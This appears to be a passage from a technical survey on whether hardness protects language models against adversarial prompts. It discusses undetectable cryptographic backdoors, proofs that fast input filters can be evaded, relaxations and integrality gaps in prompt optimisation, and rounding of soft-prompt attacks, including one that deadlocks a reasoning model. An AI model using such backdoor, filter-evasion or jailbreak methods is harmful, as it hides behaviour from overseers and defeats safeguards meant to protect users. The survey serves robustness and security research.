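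### Could training supply cryptographic hardness?

Hard puzzles can appear in neural networks without anyone designing them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) studies networks that take n whole numbers as input. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses them to m numbers, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. Such networks have pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, and finding these pairs is hard on average if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case.

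Ignoring constant factors, there are pairs of inputs whose first-layer outputs differ by at most √n / 2^(n/m) in every coordinate, but the best known polynomial-time algorithm only finds pairs that differ by up to about √m. For n = 1,000 and m = 50, these differences are 0.00003 and 7.

Bogdanov and colleagues mention text as a natural case of discrete input, but language models don't satisfy their other conditions. Developers normally train the embeddings instead of leaving them random. The attacker's goal is also different, because finding two inputs with nearly the same output doesn't help someone who wants a particular reply. The result makes it plausible that a trained network could contain average-case hardness, but it gives no reason to expect this hardness to prevent an attacker from getting a harmful reply.

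A developer might instead try to train a model to apply a secret check. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, explains why this fails when the secret enters training only through labelled examples. The paper is about backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave on certain inputs, but the argument doesn't depend on the trainer's motives. A procedure that installs a rule from labelled examples is also a way to learn the rule. Anyone with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the trainer used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, training can't install it.

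Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on a single secret position, the trained models applied it to new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and models trained to recover it reached 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 positions using secret weights, both groups stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The models had fitted 82% to 87% of their training examples by memorising them, without learning the rule.

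The theorem is about recovering a rule, not finding an input that satisfies it. Someone can know how to verify a digital signature without being able to forge one. In principle, training could therefore install a public check that is easy to learn but hard to pass. The experiment is mild evidence against this, since ordinary training failed on a cryptographic-style rule with only 16 numbers.

### When hardness falls on the developer

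Hardness can also prevent a developer from making a model robust. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, considered four explanations for the fact that all known classifiers had adversarial examples. Perhaps no robust classifier exists, or finding one takes too much data, or it takes too much computation, or nobody has hit on the right algorithm yet. They proved that excessive computation is a possible explanation by constructing a classification task with three properties:

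- An efficient algorithm can learn to classify ordinary inputs accurately.
- A modest number of examples contains enough information to find a robust classifier, if computation is unlimited.
- Any "statistical query" algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find a classifier that withstands even small changes.

A statistical query algorithm learns from approximate averages over the data instead of from individual examples. These algorithms include stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. The result for them needs no unproven assumption. Bubeck and colleagues believe their task is hard for other algorithms too, but they couldn't prove it. Like the formula checkers, the task is artificial, so it shows only that hardness could explain the weakness of real classifiers.

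The two kinds of result are compatible. When Garg and colleagues added their signatures to a task of this sort, they got a task for which no efficient learner can produce a classifier that withstands unlimited attackers, although a classifier that withstands efficient attackers exists.

For language models, a hard search also hinders developers. A developer who wants to test a model on adversarial prompts, or train it to resist them, has to find them first, and would like to find them all, whereas an attacker needs only one. If the search were truly hard, the developer could not tell a model without adversarial prompts from one whose adversarial prompts nobody had found.

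### Planted backdoors

A dishonest developer can exploit this inability to tell the two apart. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved with slight changes. The bank's accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor, because ordinary applications don't trigger it.

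Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main theorems about such backdoors. The first is that, if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored version that no efficient test can distinguish from the honest one by querying the model. Without the key, seeing altered applications doesn't help anyone alter new ones. The second theorem applies to a particular training method that uses random features, and it assumes that lattice problems are hard in the worst case. For this method, no efficient test can detect the backdoor even if the bank can inspect all the weights and training data. The company follows the prescribed method exactly and tampers only with its random numbers.

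If the honest procedure yields a robust classifier, the first theorem produces nearly what the security argument requires. Every input has an adversarial version nearby, and no efficient search finds it. But the company has the key, so the hardness protects its secret access from the bank and everyone else. The hardness is also an obstacle to certifying robustness, because a robust classifier can be indistinguishable, by any efficient test, from one with an adversarial example near every input.

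Goldwasser and colleagues suggest remedies that don't require detecting the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and require the company to prove that it used them. It could also run the classifier on several noisy copies of each input and average the results. This removes the backdoor if the noise is larger than the changes the backdoor relies on, but too much noise makes the classifier useless.

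Bogdanov and colleagues have since reported a flaw in the lattice-based backdoor that lets someone without the key efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. In their own construction, the key holder's advantage grows exponentially with n/m, and even a test with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one. They also describe two attempts to make backdoors more practical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) proves a computational version of undetectability for pre-trained image classifiers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that its backdoor withstood several defences applied after training.

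Cryptographic backdoors also exist for transformers. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights, aiming to prevent even someone with full access to the model from eliciting the hidden behaviour. This is the closest thing to a language model that cryptography protects against prompt search. Its hardness was built in directly rather than learned in training, and it hides harmful behaviour from the people looking for it.

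### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia offer separate filters that screen a language model's inputs or outputs. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that hardness can defeat this defence as well. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of adversarial prompts for it such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

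The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The model has enough time to solve them and the filter doesn't. Producing an adversarial prompt takes about as long as producing a harmless one, so the attacker has no search to carry out, and only the defender faces a hard problem.

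Two further theorems extend the result to any polynomial-time filter. They replace time-lock puzzles with more standard cryptographic assumptions, but they require a model that cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by having a public key the attacker can use.

Ball and colleagues also proved a theorem about filters that check a model's replies. For every model there is another, about equally fast, whose harmful replies no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's replies, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof constructs the standard of harm along with the second model, so no efficient observer could recognise this kind of harm. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that this standard depends only on the reply, whereas the filter also sees the prompt. Ball and colleagues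 accept that filtering replies is easy when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore doesn't cover dangerous instructions in plain language, because a filter can read them as easily as the attacker can.

The theorem about prompts, like the NP-hardness proofs, states that some model exists with the required property. Ball and colleagues admit that their model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in smart contracts (programs that control digital money) on the Ethereum network. The flaw had seemed artificial until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The theft is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it isn't evidence that ordinary chatbots have the property.

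The main theorem also doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the model, and would still have to make sure the filter itself was safe. These are serious practical objections about cost and trust, but a developer willing to run two equally capable models can still try to catch the prompts a weaker filter would miss.

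*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes obfuscated instructions and conversations that reveal their harmful purpose only gradually as practical examples of the same gap. They are similar in that the model picks up something the filter misses. But a successful disguise shows only that one filter failed, while the theorem rules out every fast filter for a specially built model.

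## Continuous relaxations and the integrality gap

The hardness results so far concern searches over whole tokens. Optimisers often allow fractional choices in such problems, solve the resulting continuous problem, and then look for a whole solution nearby. How much this helps an attacker depends partly on how much better the best fractional prompt is than the best real one.

### From tokens to fractions

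Let x(i,v) be 1 if position i holds token v and 0 otherwise. A string of n tokens is then a table with n rows and |V| columns, and each row is the one-hot vector of one token:

x(i,v) ∈ {0, 1}, and Σᵥ x(i,v) = 1 for every position i

For 20 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table has 2 million entries. A relaxation replaces the first condition with 0 ≤ x(i,v) ≤ 1, so a position can hold 0.7 of one token and 0.3 of another.

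The target loss is defined only for strings, so the relaxed problem also needs a loss for fractional tables. The relaxations below differ mainly in how they define it. Their losses all equal the target loss on real strings, which has two consequences that the textbook *Discrete graphical models* (2020) proves for linear programmes. The lowest relaxed loss can't be higher than the loss of the best string, because every string is still allowed. And if the best relaxed solution consists of whole tokens, it is also the best string.

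The integrality gap measures how far the relaxed optimum is from the discrete one. Dughmi (2009) defines it as a ratio in *Submodular Functions*, but for the target loss the difference is easier to interpret, because a difference of d changes the target's probability by a factor of eᵈ. If the best relaxed prompt has a loss of 0.1 and the best string has a loss of 3, the gap is 2.9, and the relaxation overstates the best achievable probability by a factor of about 18.

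### When each position contributes separately

In the simplest case, the loss is a sum of one contribution per position, L(s) = c₁(s₁) + … + cₙ(sₙ). The natural extension to fractions is linear:

minimise Σᵢ Σᵥ cᵢ(v) · x(i,v)

This is a linear programme (LP), and each position's part of it is a weighted average of the contributions of the possible tokens there. A weighted average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. If three tokens would contribute 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, no mixture of them contributes less than 0.4, and putting all the weight on the second token achieves that. The LP therefore always has an optimum made of whole tokens, so there is no integrality gap. As the first section showed, though, the search is easy in this case anyway.

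The gradient approximation from the first section has this form because it adds up the estimated effects of single swaps. At least one of its minimisers is therefore always a whole string, but that string may be a poor choice for the actual model.

Even in this case, a joint limit on the positions, such as a cap on the sum of the tokens' penalties, can make the search NP-hard by turning it into a knapsack problem.

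### When pairs of positions interact

Now suppose that the loss also contains a term cᵢⱼ(v,w) for each pair of positions, which depends on both tokens. With whole tokens, the product x(i,v) · x(j,w) is 1 exactly when position i holds v and position j holds w. Products aren't linear, so the standard method gives each one its own variable, y(i,v; j,w), and minimises

Σᵢ Σᵥ cᵢ(v) · x(i,v) + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Σᵥ Σ_w cᵢⱼ(v,w) · y(i,v; j,w)

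Without further constraints, the pair variables could contradict the tokens. The LP therefore requires them to be non-negative and to add up correctly:

Σ_w y(i,v; j,w) = x(i,v), and Σᵥ y(i,v; j,w) = x(j,w)

If position i holds v and position j holds w, these constraints force every pair variable for i and j that involves any other token to 0, so the variable for v and w must be 1. The LP therefore gives the true loss on real strings. On fractional tables, the pair variables for positions i and j form a probability distribution over pairs of tokens, and the constraints ensure that these distributions have the same marginal at any position they share.

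*LPQP for MAP* (2012) traces this LP to work by Schlesinger in 1976. Researchers developed it for problems such as image analysis, where each pixel gets a label, much as each position in a prompt gets a token. Wainwright, Jaakkola and Willsky note in *MAP estimation via agreement on trees* that the number of constraints grows only polynomially, at most about as fast as the square of the number of positions times the square of the number of labels. The LP is still enormous for prompts. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 190 pairs of positions and 100,000² token combinations for each pair, which makes 1.9 trillion pair variables.

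Three positions and two tokens, A and B, are enough to produce a gap. Suppose a string scores one point for each pair of positions whose tokens differ, and the attacker wants the highest score. (The corresponding loss is 3 minus the score.) The string AAB scores 2, because its third token differs from the other two. No string scores 3, since two of the three positions must hold the same token.

The LP can do better. It gives A and B a weight of ½ at every position, and sets the pair variables for each pair of positions as follows:

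| | Second token A | Second token B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First token A** | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **First token B** | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| **Total** | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Every row and column sums to ½, as the constraints require. All of each pair's weight is on combinations whose two values differ, so each pair scores 1 and the total is 3. The integrality gap is 1 as a difference, or 1.5 as a ratio.

Each pair's table is possible on its own, as a coin toss between AB and BA, but no string can satisfy all three. If the first token is A, the second must be B and the third A, but the first and third tokens also have to differ. The constraints don't rule this out because they only check the pairs against single positions, not against a complete string.

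This fractional solution is also the only one that scores 3. A score of 3 requires every pair to always differ, so the weight on A at the first position equals the weight on B at the second, which equals the weight on A at the third, which equals the weight on B at the first. Every weight is therefore ½, and the attacker learns nothing about which token to put at any position.

### Averaging the embeddings

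The LP requires costs for tokens and pairs, which a language model doesn't provide, but the model can handle fractions directly because multiplying the embedding matrix by a row of fractional weights gives a weighted average of token embeddings. In the mean-embedding relaxation, the attacker feeds these averages to the model and computes the loss as usual. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues used such averages in GBDA, one of the two text attacks that Carlini and colleagues later tested. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024), Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised the fractional table itself by gradient descent.

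A relaxation can fail even with one position and two tokens. Suppose the embedding e is a single number, the two tokens have embeddings −1 and +1, and the loss is e². Each token has a loss of 1, but an even mixture has an embedding of 0 and a loss of 0, so the gap is 1. The relaxed problem is convex and a computer would solve it instantly, but its solution corresponds to neither token.

If x is the weight on the token at +1, the embedding e is 2x − 1 and the loss e² is 4x² − 4x + 1. For a whole token, x is 0 or 1, so x² equals x and the loss is 1. *Concave Roofs and Downward Recovery for DR-Submodular Polynomial Maximization* (2026) describes this replacement of powers in general, and distinguishes a continuous function from the function obtained by interpolating its values at whole points. Someone who can only type text cannot distinguish a network with loss e² from one whose loss is always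 1, but their mean-embedding gaps are 1 and 0 respectively. The gap depends on how a network responds to vectors that no text produces, so a developer could in principle change it without changing the model's behaviour on any real prompt.

Mixtures are also ambiguous. Llama 3.1 405B has far more tokens than embedding dimensions, so many different mixtures give the same vector. If the example had a third token at 0, the gap would vanish, because that token has a loss of 0. But the even mixture of −1 and +1 would give the optimiser the same loss, even though neither of those tokens is a good solution by itself.

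Geisler and colleagues try to control the error with the sum of the squared weights at each position, which is 1 for a whole token and smaller for a mixture. In the example, requiring this sum to be at least 0.82 would force one token to have at least 90% of the weight. The embedding would then be at least 0.8 away from 0, so the lowest loss would be 0.64 and the gap 0.36. However, the allowed mixtures would form two separate intervals, one near each token, and an optimiser that moves in small steps couldn't cross between them, so tightening the relaxation brings back some of the original choice between tokens.

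### Averaging the losses

The attacker can instead treat the weights at each position as probabilities, draw every token independently, and minimise the average loss of the resulting strings:

F(x) = Σₛ x(1,s₁) · x(2,s₂) · … · x(n,sₙ) · L(s)

This is the expected-loss relaxation. Mathematicians call F the multilinear extension of L because F is linear in each position's weights when the weights at the other positions are fixed.

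The expected-loss relaxation never has a gap. The products in the formula are the probabilities of the strings and add up to 1, so F(x) is a weighted average of real losses. At least one string that the distribution can produce has a loss no higher than this average, so the lowest value of F equals the loss of the best string. In the example with tokens at −1 and +1, every mixture has an expected loss of 1, the same as the loss of each token. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Binary Optimization*, state the result for 0/1 variables, and Dughmi gives the corresponding result for set functions. The same argument works for a vocabulary of any size.

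Since the two problems have the same optimal value, finding that value is as hard for F as for the original search. The difficulty now appears in the shape of F. Take two positions and the following losses:

| String | Loss |
|---|---|
| AA | 0 |
| AB | 2 |
| BA | 2 |
| BB | 1 |

The best string is AA, but an optimiser that starts near BB will go to BB, because a small shift towards A at either position raises the expected loss. If both positions shift towards A together, the expected loss rises from 1 to 1.33, when A has a third of the weight, and then falls to 0, so it isn't convex. An optimiser taking small steps can get stuck in the same way at any string for which every single-token swap increases the loss, which is also where a search that tries one swap at a time would get stuck. Near such a string, the change in F is approximately the sum of the effects of single swaps, each multiplied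 by its small probability, so F rises in every direction.

F can also be flat at a point that isn't optimal. In the game with three positions, drawing each token with a fair coin gives an expected score of 1.5, and changing one position's probabilities has no effect while the others stay at ½. Gradient descent started at this point therefore doesn't move. The game is Max-Cut on a triangle, where Max-Cut is the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Liu and colleagues give the general version of this example for Max-Cut.

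Minimising F can be hard even when computing it is easy. The formula for F has 10¹⁰⁰ terms for a 20-token prompt, but an attacker can estimate F from random samples, and for some problems F can be computed exactly without adding up every term. In 3-SAT, F is the expected number of failed clauses, which is easy to compute because the probability that a clause fails is the product of three numbers. The procedure from the previous section that satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses uses this quantity, but minimising it is still NP-hard.

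Problems that are hard in the worst case can still be solved well in practice. Liu and colleagues add a term to the objective that at first makes the problem more convex and later penalises fractional values. When variables stall at ½, the method pushes them away from it. They prove that the method reaches a whole-number solution, though not necessarily the best one. It found high-quality solutions within seconds on problems with up to 20,000 variables.

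GBDA combines the two kinds of averaging. Guo and colleagues start from the expected loss but replace each randomly drawn token with a randomly drawn mixture of tokens, so that they can compute gradients through the model. A setting called the temperature controls how close the mixtures are to single tokens. In the example with tokens at −1 and +1, most draws at a high temperature are close to an even mixture and have a loss near 0, while most draws at a low temperature are close to one of the tokens and have a loss near 1. The guarantee of no gap therefore doesn't apply to the loss GBDA minimises. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that sampled texts may fail even after the optimiser has succeeded, so they draw several and test them.

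### Why some difficulty always remains

The three-position game separates these approaches, because they give different scores to the same fractional table, in which every weight is ½:

| How to score the table | Score |
|---|---|
| LP with pair variables | 3 |
| Best joint distribution over strings | 2 |
| Independent draws | 1.5 |

In the middle row, the tokens can depend on each other, for instance when AAB and BBA are chosen with equal probability. For a loss, the corresponding extension assigns each table the lowest average loss of any joint distribution with that table's weights. Dughmi calls this extension the convex closure. It has no integrality gap, and because it is convex, every local minimum is a global minimum. However, computing it can be NP-hard. Dughmi presents a proof that computing the concave closure, the analogue for maximisation, is NP-hard even for scores like those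 in this game, which count the edges between two groups.

One can also write the original search as an exact LP by assigning each string a probability and minimising the average loss. This LP has no integrality gap because the optimum puts all the probability on the best string. But it has one variable per string, |V|ⁿ in total, so solving it is no easier than checking every string.

| Relaxation | Can there be a gap? | Obstacle to solving it |
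|---|---|---|
| LP with pair variables | Yes | None beyond its size, which is polynomial |
| Mean-embedding | Yes | Usually non-convex |
| Expected-loss | No | Non-convex, and NP-hard in general |
| Convex closure | No | NP-hard in general to compute |
| One variable per string | No | Exponentially many variables |

NP-hardness explains this pattern. If prompt search is NP-hard for a family of models, then unless P = NP, every relaxation must either have a gap on some of those models or take more than polynomial time to solve on some of them. A relaxation without either problem would make it possible to decide in polynomial time whether a prompt with a loss of at most α exists, by comparing the relaxed optimum with α. If a computer could also convert the relaxed solution in polynomial time into a string that is at least as good, it would find the best prompt, but the argument doesn't require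 this step.

For 3-SAT, Håstad's theorem implies that every polynomial-time relaxation has a gap of at least 8/7, unless P = NP. Suppose that such a relaxation never overstated the largest satisfiable share of the clauses by more than some fixed factor below 8/7. It would return at least 1 for a satisfiable formula and less than 1 for a formula in which no assignment satisfies more than slightly over 7/8 of the clauses. It could therefore distinguish the two kinds of formula, which is NP-hard.

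Like the hardness proofs, these conclusions are about families of models, not the particular model behind a chatbot.

### Tokens, mixtures and arbitrary vectors

An attacker who can feed vectors into the model doesn't have to stop at averages of embeddings. A soft prompt can use any vectors at all. For a fixed number of positions, this gives three sets of possible inputs, each contained in the next:

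real tokens ⊂ mixtures of tokens ⊂ all vectors

The set of mixtures is the convex hull of the token embeddings, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. A larger set can only lower the minimum, so the optimal losses come in the opposite order:

best soft prompt ≤ best mixture ≤ best string = expected-loss optimum

Both inequalities can be strict. With tokens at −1 and +1 and a loss of e², each token has a loss of 1, but an equal mixture of the two has a loss of 0. If the loss is (e − 3)² instead, the best mixture is the token at +1, with a loss of 4, so an optimiser restricted to mixtures finds the best token. An unrestricted optimiser finds a soft prompt with a loss of 0 at the vector 3, which no text can produce.

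Yu and colleagues prove that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers, to within a given loss, using hard prompts of polynomial length. They contrast this with earlier proofs that soft prompts can make a suitable transformer memorise any finite dataset. Hard prompts can't do this because there are too few of them. A thousand yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible sets of answers, but there are only about 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. Each prompt can make at most one complete set of answers more than 50% likely, so for almost all the sets, no 20-token prompt does so. An attacker who wants one particular reply has a much less demanding task, which this argument doesn't show to be impossible.

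### What a gap means for security

The integrality gap measures how far a relaxation overstates the best attack. If a defender can prove that no relaxed prompt has a loss below 5, then no real string of that length does either. This proof requires the true relaxed optimum or a lower bound on it. Gradient descent guarantees neither when the problem is non-convex, because it may miss a better relaxed prompt. If the best relaxed prompt has a loss of 0.1, the best string's loss could still be much higher, so a soft prompt that breaks a model doesn't prove that a hard prompt can.

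A large gap doesn't show that sufficient attacks are rare. Suppose the game has 20 positions, still with one point for each pair that differs. The LP reaches the full 190 points by giving every token a weight of ½, while the best string has ten of each token and scores 100, which leaves a gap of 90 points. But if an attacker needs only 90 points, any string with 7 to 13 As is enough. About 88% of all strings qualify, so an attacker who chose each token by coin toss would usually succeed on the first try.

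Sufficient attacks can also be rare when there is no gap. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the string has 20 positions, and the loss is the number of positions that don't hold one particular token. Each position contributes to the loss separately, so there is no gap, but only one string in 10¹⁰⁰ has a loss of 0. An attacker who can measure the loss can still find that string easily by working through the positions one at a time. The size of the gap, the number of sufficient attacks and the difficulty of finding one are separate facts about a model.

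Experiments can't measure the gap directly on a large model, because nobody knows the loss of the best string. Instead, they compare the best soft or mixed prompt found by one optimiser with the best string found by another. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), for example, 20 soft tokens were more effective than 20 real ones at getting two small models to answer in German. Such a difference may reflect a true gap, a weak search over strings, or both. It can also understate the gap if the soft prompt was far from optimal.

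### When relaxations are tight

A relaxation is tight when it has no gap. The LP with pair variables is guaranteed to be tight for some kinds of loss, including those where interactions between positions are weak compared with the differences between tokens at each position. Suppose that there are 20 positions and that no pair term can change the loss by more than 0.01. The 19 pairs that involve a given position can then change the loss by at most 0.19. If, ignoring the pair terms, one token at each position is better than every alternative by more than 0.19, it remains better whatever tokens are at the other positions. The LP then finds the best string, which consists of these tokens. Even if some positions have no such token, the gap is at most 190 × 0.01 = 1.9, because there are 190 pairs.

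Strong interactions create no gap if they form a tree, meaning that no chain of interacting pairs leads back to where it started. Suppose the only interactions are between positions 1 and 2 and between positions 2 and 3. One can draw the first token using the LP's weights, the second using the pair variables for positions 1 and 2, and the third using those for positions 2 and 3. The consistency constraints ensure that both sets of pair variables give position 2 the same weights. The average loss of the resulting strings therefore equals the LP's value, so at least one string has a loss no higher than that value. In the three-position game, the same procedure always makes the first and third tokens equal, but the LP's solution treats them as different. The gap is possible because the interaction between positions 1 and 3 closes a loop.

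*Bottleneck potentials in Markov Random Fields* (2019) notes that the LP is also tight for some submodular interactions (submodularity is a condition related to diminishing returns). One example, with two candidate tokens per position, is a loss that is lower when neighbouring positions match. The LP stays tight even when these interactions form loops, because all the positions in a loop can match at once, whereas three positions in a triangle can't all differ with only two tokens.

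For other losses, adding variables for groups of three or more positions can tighten the LP. In the three-position game, adding a variable for each of the eight strings closes the gap. *Tightening LP Relaxations for MAP using Message Passing* (2012) explains that guaranteeing an exact solution this way requires groups about as large as the treewidth, a measure of how far a network of interactions is from being a tree. If every position interacts with every other, the groups must contain essentially the whole prompt, so the LP again needs one variable per string.

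The mean-embedding relaxation can also be nearly tight when real inputs are closely spaced. If every mixture lies within a distance δ of some real input, and the loss changes by at most K per unit distance, the gap is at most K × δ. This explains why discreteness hardly matters for images, whose pixel values lie close together. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives a related condition for paraphrases that fool a text classifier. Its continuous analysis agrees with a search over a finite set of paraphrases if that set covers the continuous neighbourhood closely enough. Tokens can't cover an embedding space in this way. Llama 3.1 405B's embeddings have 16,384 dimensions, so even one token for each combination of high and low values would require 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ tokens.

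Transformers don't obviously have any of the helpful structures. Each position can attend to all the earlier ones, so the interactions between tokens form many loops, and successive layers create effects that depend on more than two tokens at once. We would need to measure whether these interactions are weak enough for a relaxation to be nearly tight.

More is known about a single attention head, the component that lets one position gather information from others. It gives every position j a score sⱼ and a value hⱼ, and outputs the average of the values with weights proportional to e^(sⱼ). In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026), the task is to find the largest output, measured along some chosen direction, that any allowed input can cause. The weights must add up to 1, so attention gained by one position is lost by the others. It therefore looks as if the tokens interact,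 but if the reading position's own token stays fixed, the problem separates. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σⱼ e^(sⱼ) · (hⱼ − λ) > 0

Each term depends on a single token, so we can maximise each term separately and then adjust λ until the total is zero. If the token at the reading position can also change, we repeat the calculation for each possible token there. With 20 positions and 100,000 candidates for each, this means checking about 190 billion pairs of a reading token and another token, instead of 10¹⁰⁰ strings. The exact search over tokens is therefore feasible for one attention head.

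A mixture of tokens can still give a higher output than any single token here. Suppose one position has a fixed token with a score of 0 and a value of 0, and another can hold either of two tokens. Token A has a score of 0 and a value of 4, which gives an output of 2. Token B has a score of 4 and a value of 0, which gives an output of 0. A mixture of 75% A and 25% B has a score of 1 and a value of 3, which gives an output of about 2.19. The mixture does better than A because its higher score gives it more attention weight, and it keeps three quarters of A's value.

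Continuous inputs can also be harder to search than listed tokens. Ataei proves that finding the largest output is NP-hard when the vectors of the reading position and one other position both vary, each coordinate within its own range. The proof encodes Max-Cut in the score between the two positions. If this score can move by a moderate amount, even estimating the largest output to within 1/200 of its range is NP-hard. Ataei concludes that the hardness comes from the interaction between the two vectors, "and not from discreteness".

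For small changes to the vectors, Ataei constructs a relaxation with a bound on the gap that shrinks with the square of the size of the change. On the attention heads of GPT-2 small, this relaxation was typically four to twenty times tighter than the usual method, which bounds one operation at a time. But replacing a token usually moves its embedding a long way, and the guarantee becomes useless when attention scores can change substantially. The exact method for listed tokens doesn't extend to a whole model either. After the first layer, the vector at each position depends on the tokens before it, so the positions no longer vary independently. None of these results bounds the gap for the target loss of a complete language model when an attacker can choose the tokens freely.

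## Turning fractional prompts back into tokens

Solving a relaxed problem gives an attacker a table of fractional weights or a set of vectors. Because a chat window accepts neither, the attacker needs a rounding rule to turn the result into tokens. Rounding can preserve almost all of an attack's strength or destroy it, depending on the rule and the relaxation.

### Rounding a table of weights

The simplest rule picks the token with the largest weight at each position. *GhostPrompt* (2026), an attack on models that take both images and text, still uses this rule to round its optimised table of weights. The rule works well when one token at each position has nearly all the weight, but can fail badly when the weights are close. In the three-position game, where a string scores a point for each pair of positions whose tokens differ, the LP gives A and B a weight of ½ everywhere. If ties go to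 A, the rule returns AAA, which scores 0, the lowest possible score. The same happens without ties if A has a weight of 0.51 at every position.

Independent sampling draws a token for each position, using the weights as probabilities. In the game with weights of ½, two of the eight strings (AAA and BBB) score 0 and the other six score 2, so a draw reaches the optimum 75% of the time and the average score is 1.5. The attacker can draw several strings and keep the best, but this takes many draws when many positions have to be right at once. Suppose a sufficient attack needs one particular token at each of 20 positions. If each of these tokens has a weight of 0.9, a draw succeeds 12% of the time, while the largest-weight rule succeeds immediately. With weights of 0.5, about one draw in a million succeeds.

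A more careful rule fixes one position at a time. For each candidate token, it computes the expected score if that token is fixed and the remaining positions are still random, and it keeps the best token. This is the method of conditional expectations, which the earlier procedure for satisfying 7/8 of the clauses in a 3-SAT formula also uses. In the three-position game it works as follows:

| Position to fix | Expected score with A | Expected score with B | Choice |
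|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 1.5 | A (tie) |
| Second | 1 | 2 | B |
| Third | 2 | 2 | A (tie) |

The result is ABA, which scores 2, the highest possible score. The rule starts from the same average of 1.5 as sampling, but it can never end below 1.5. At each step, the expected score is a weighted average over the candidate tokens, so choosing at least one of them keeps the expected score as high or raises it.

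The guarantee doesn't ensure that the rule finds the prompt with the lowest loss. Take the earlier example with two positions, where AA has a loss of 0, AB and BA have a loss of 2, and BB has a loss of 1. If A has a weight of 0.3 at both positions, fixing the first token as A gives an expected loss of 1.4 and fixing it as B gives 1.3. The rule therefore chooses B, then B again. If A had the same weight at both positions and that weight were above a third, the rule would return AA.

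For a language model, estimating the expected losses also takes a lot of computation. With 20 positions, 100,000 candidates at each and 100 random completions per candidate, the rule needs 200 million evaluations. But it only has to consider tokens with nonzero weight, so if the optimiser has narrowed each position to ten tokens, 20,000 evaluations are enough. Because the losses are estimates, the guarantee holds only approximately. It also applies only to the expected loss. A mixture can have a much lower mean-embedding loss than any single token, and in that case no rounding rule can preserve the lower loss.

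### Rounding a vector to the nearest token

A soft prompt comes without weights, so the usual rule replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. This rule can pick a worse token because the loss rises faster in some directions than in others, and distance doesn't account for that. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, a and b, and the loss is 100a² + b², so the best soft prompt is at (0, 0). The rule picks a token at (0.5, 0), which has a loss of 25, over a token at (0, 2), which is four times as far away but has a loss of 4.

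Soft prompts also tend to be far from every token. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) measured this for soft prompts produced by speech adapters, networks that convert recorded speech into vectors for a language model. The median cosine similarity between these soft prompts and their nearest token embeddings was 0.11 to 0.14, an angle of more than 80 degrees, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 between a real token's embedding and its nearest neighbour. These soft prompts come from a different kind of training than attacks do, but other work finds a similar separation. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Khashabi and colleagues that the nearest tokens to a soft prompt are often uninformative and sometimes contradict the task the prompt performs.

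The most thorough test on an attack comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*. They optimised a single vector that makes a reasoning model keep rechecking its reasoning instead of answering. With this vector in front of the question, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama reached the 4,000-token limit on all 50 test problems, compared with 2% normally. When they replaced the vector with the nearest token, the loss returned to about where it had been before optimisation.

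Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the rounding:

- They trained two successful vectors separately and tested points on the line between them. The loss was low near both ends, but the nearest tokens had a high loss along the whole line.
- They added random noise during training, to find a vector that would tolerate a larger displacement. Training still succeeded when the noise was ten times the typical spread of the model's embedding values, but projection still failed.
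- They projected the vector onto the nearest token every few hundred steps and then resumed training. The loss jumped each time, and the jumps didn't shrink.
- They measured distance in other ways, compressed the embeddings to fewer dimensions before projecting, and used ten vectors instead of one. None of this preserved the attack.

The noise experiment suggests that tolerating random displacements isn't enough for a vector to survive rounding, because rounding moves it far in one particular direction and nothing in the training kept it near a token. Zhang and colleagues eventually gave up on finding existing tokens and wrote the vector into the model's embedding table. That works only for an attacker who can tamper with the model before others download it.

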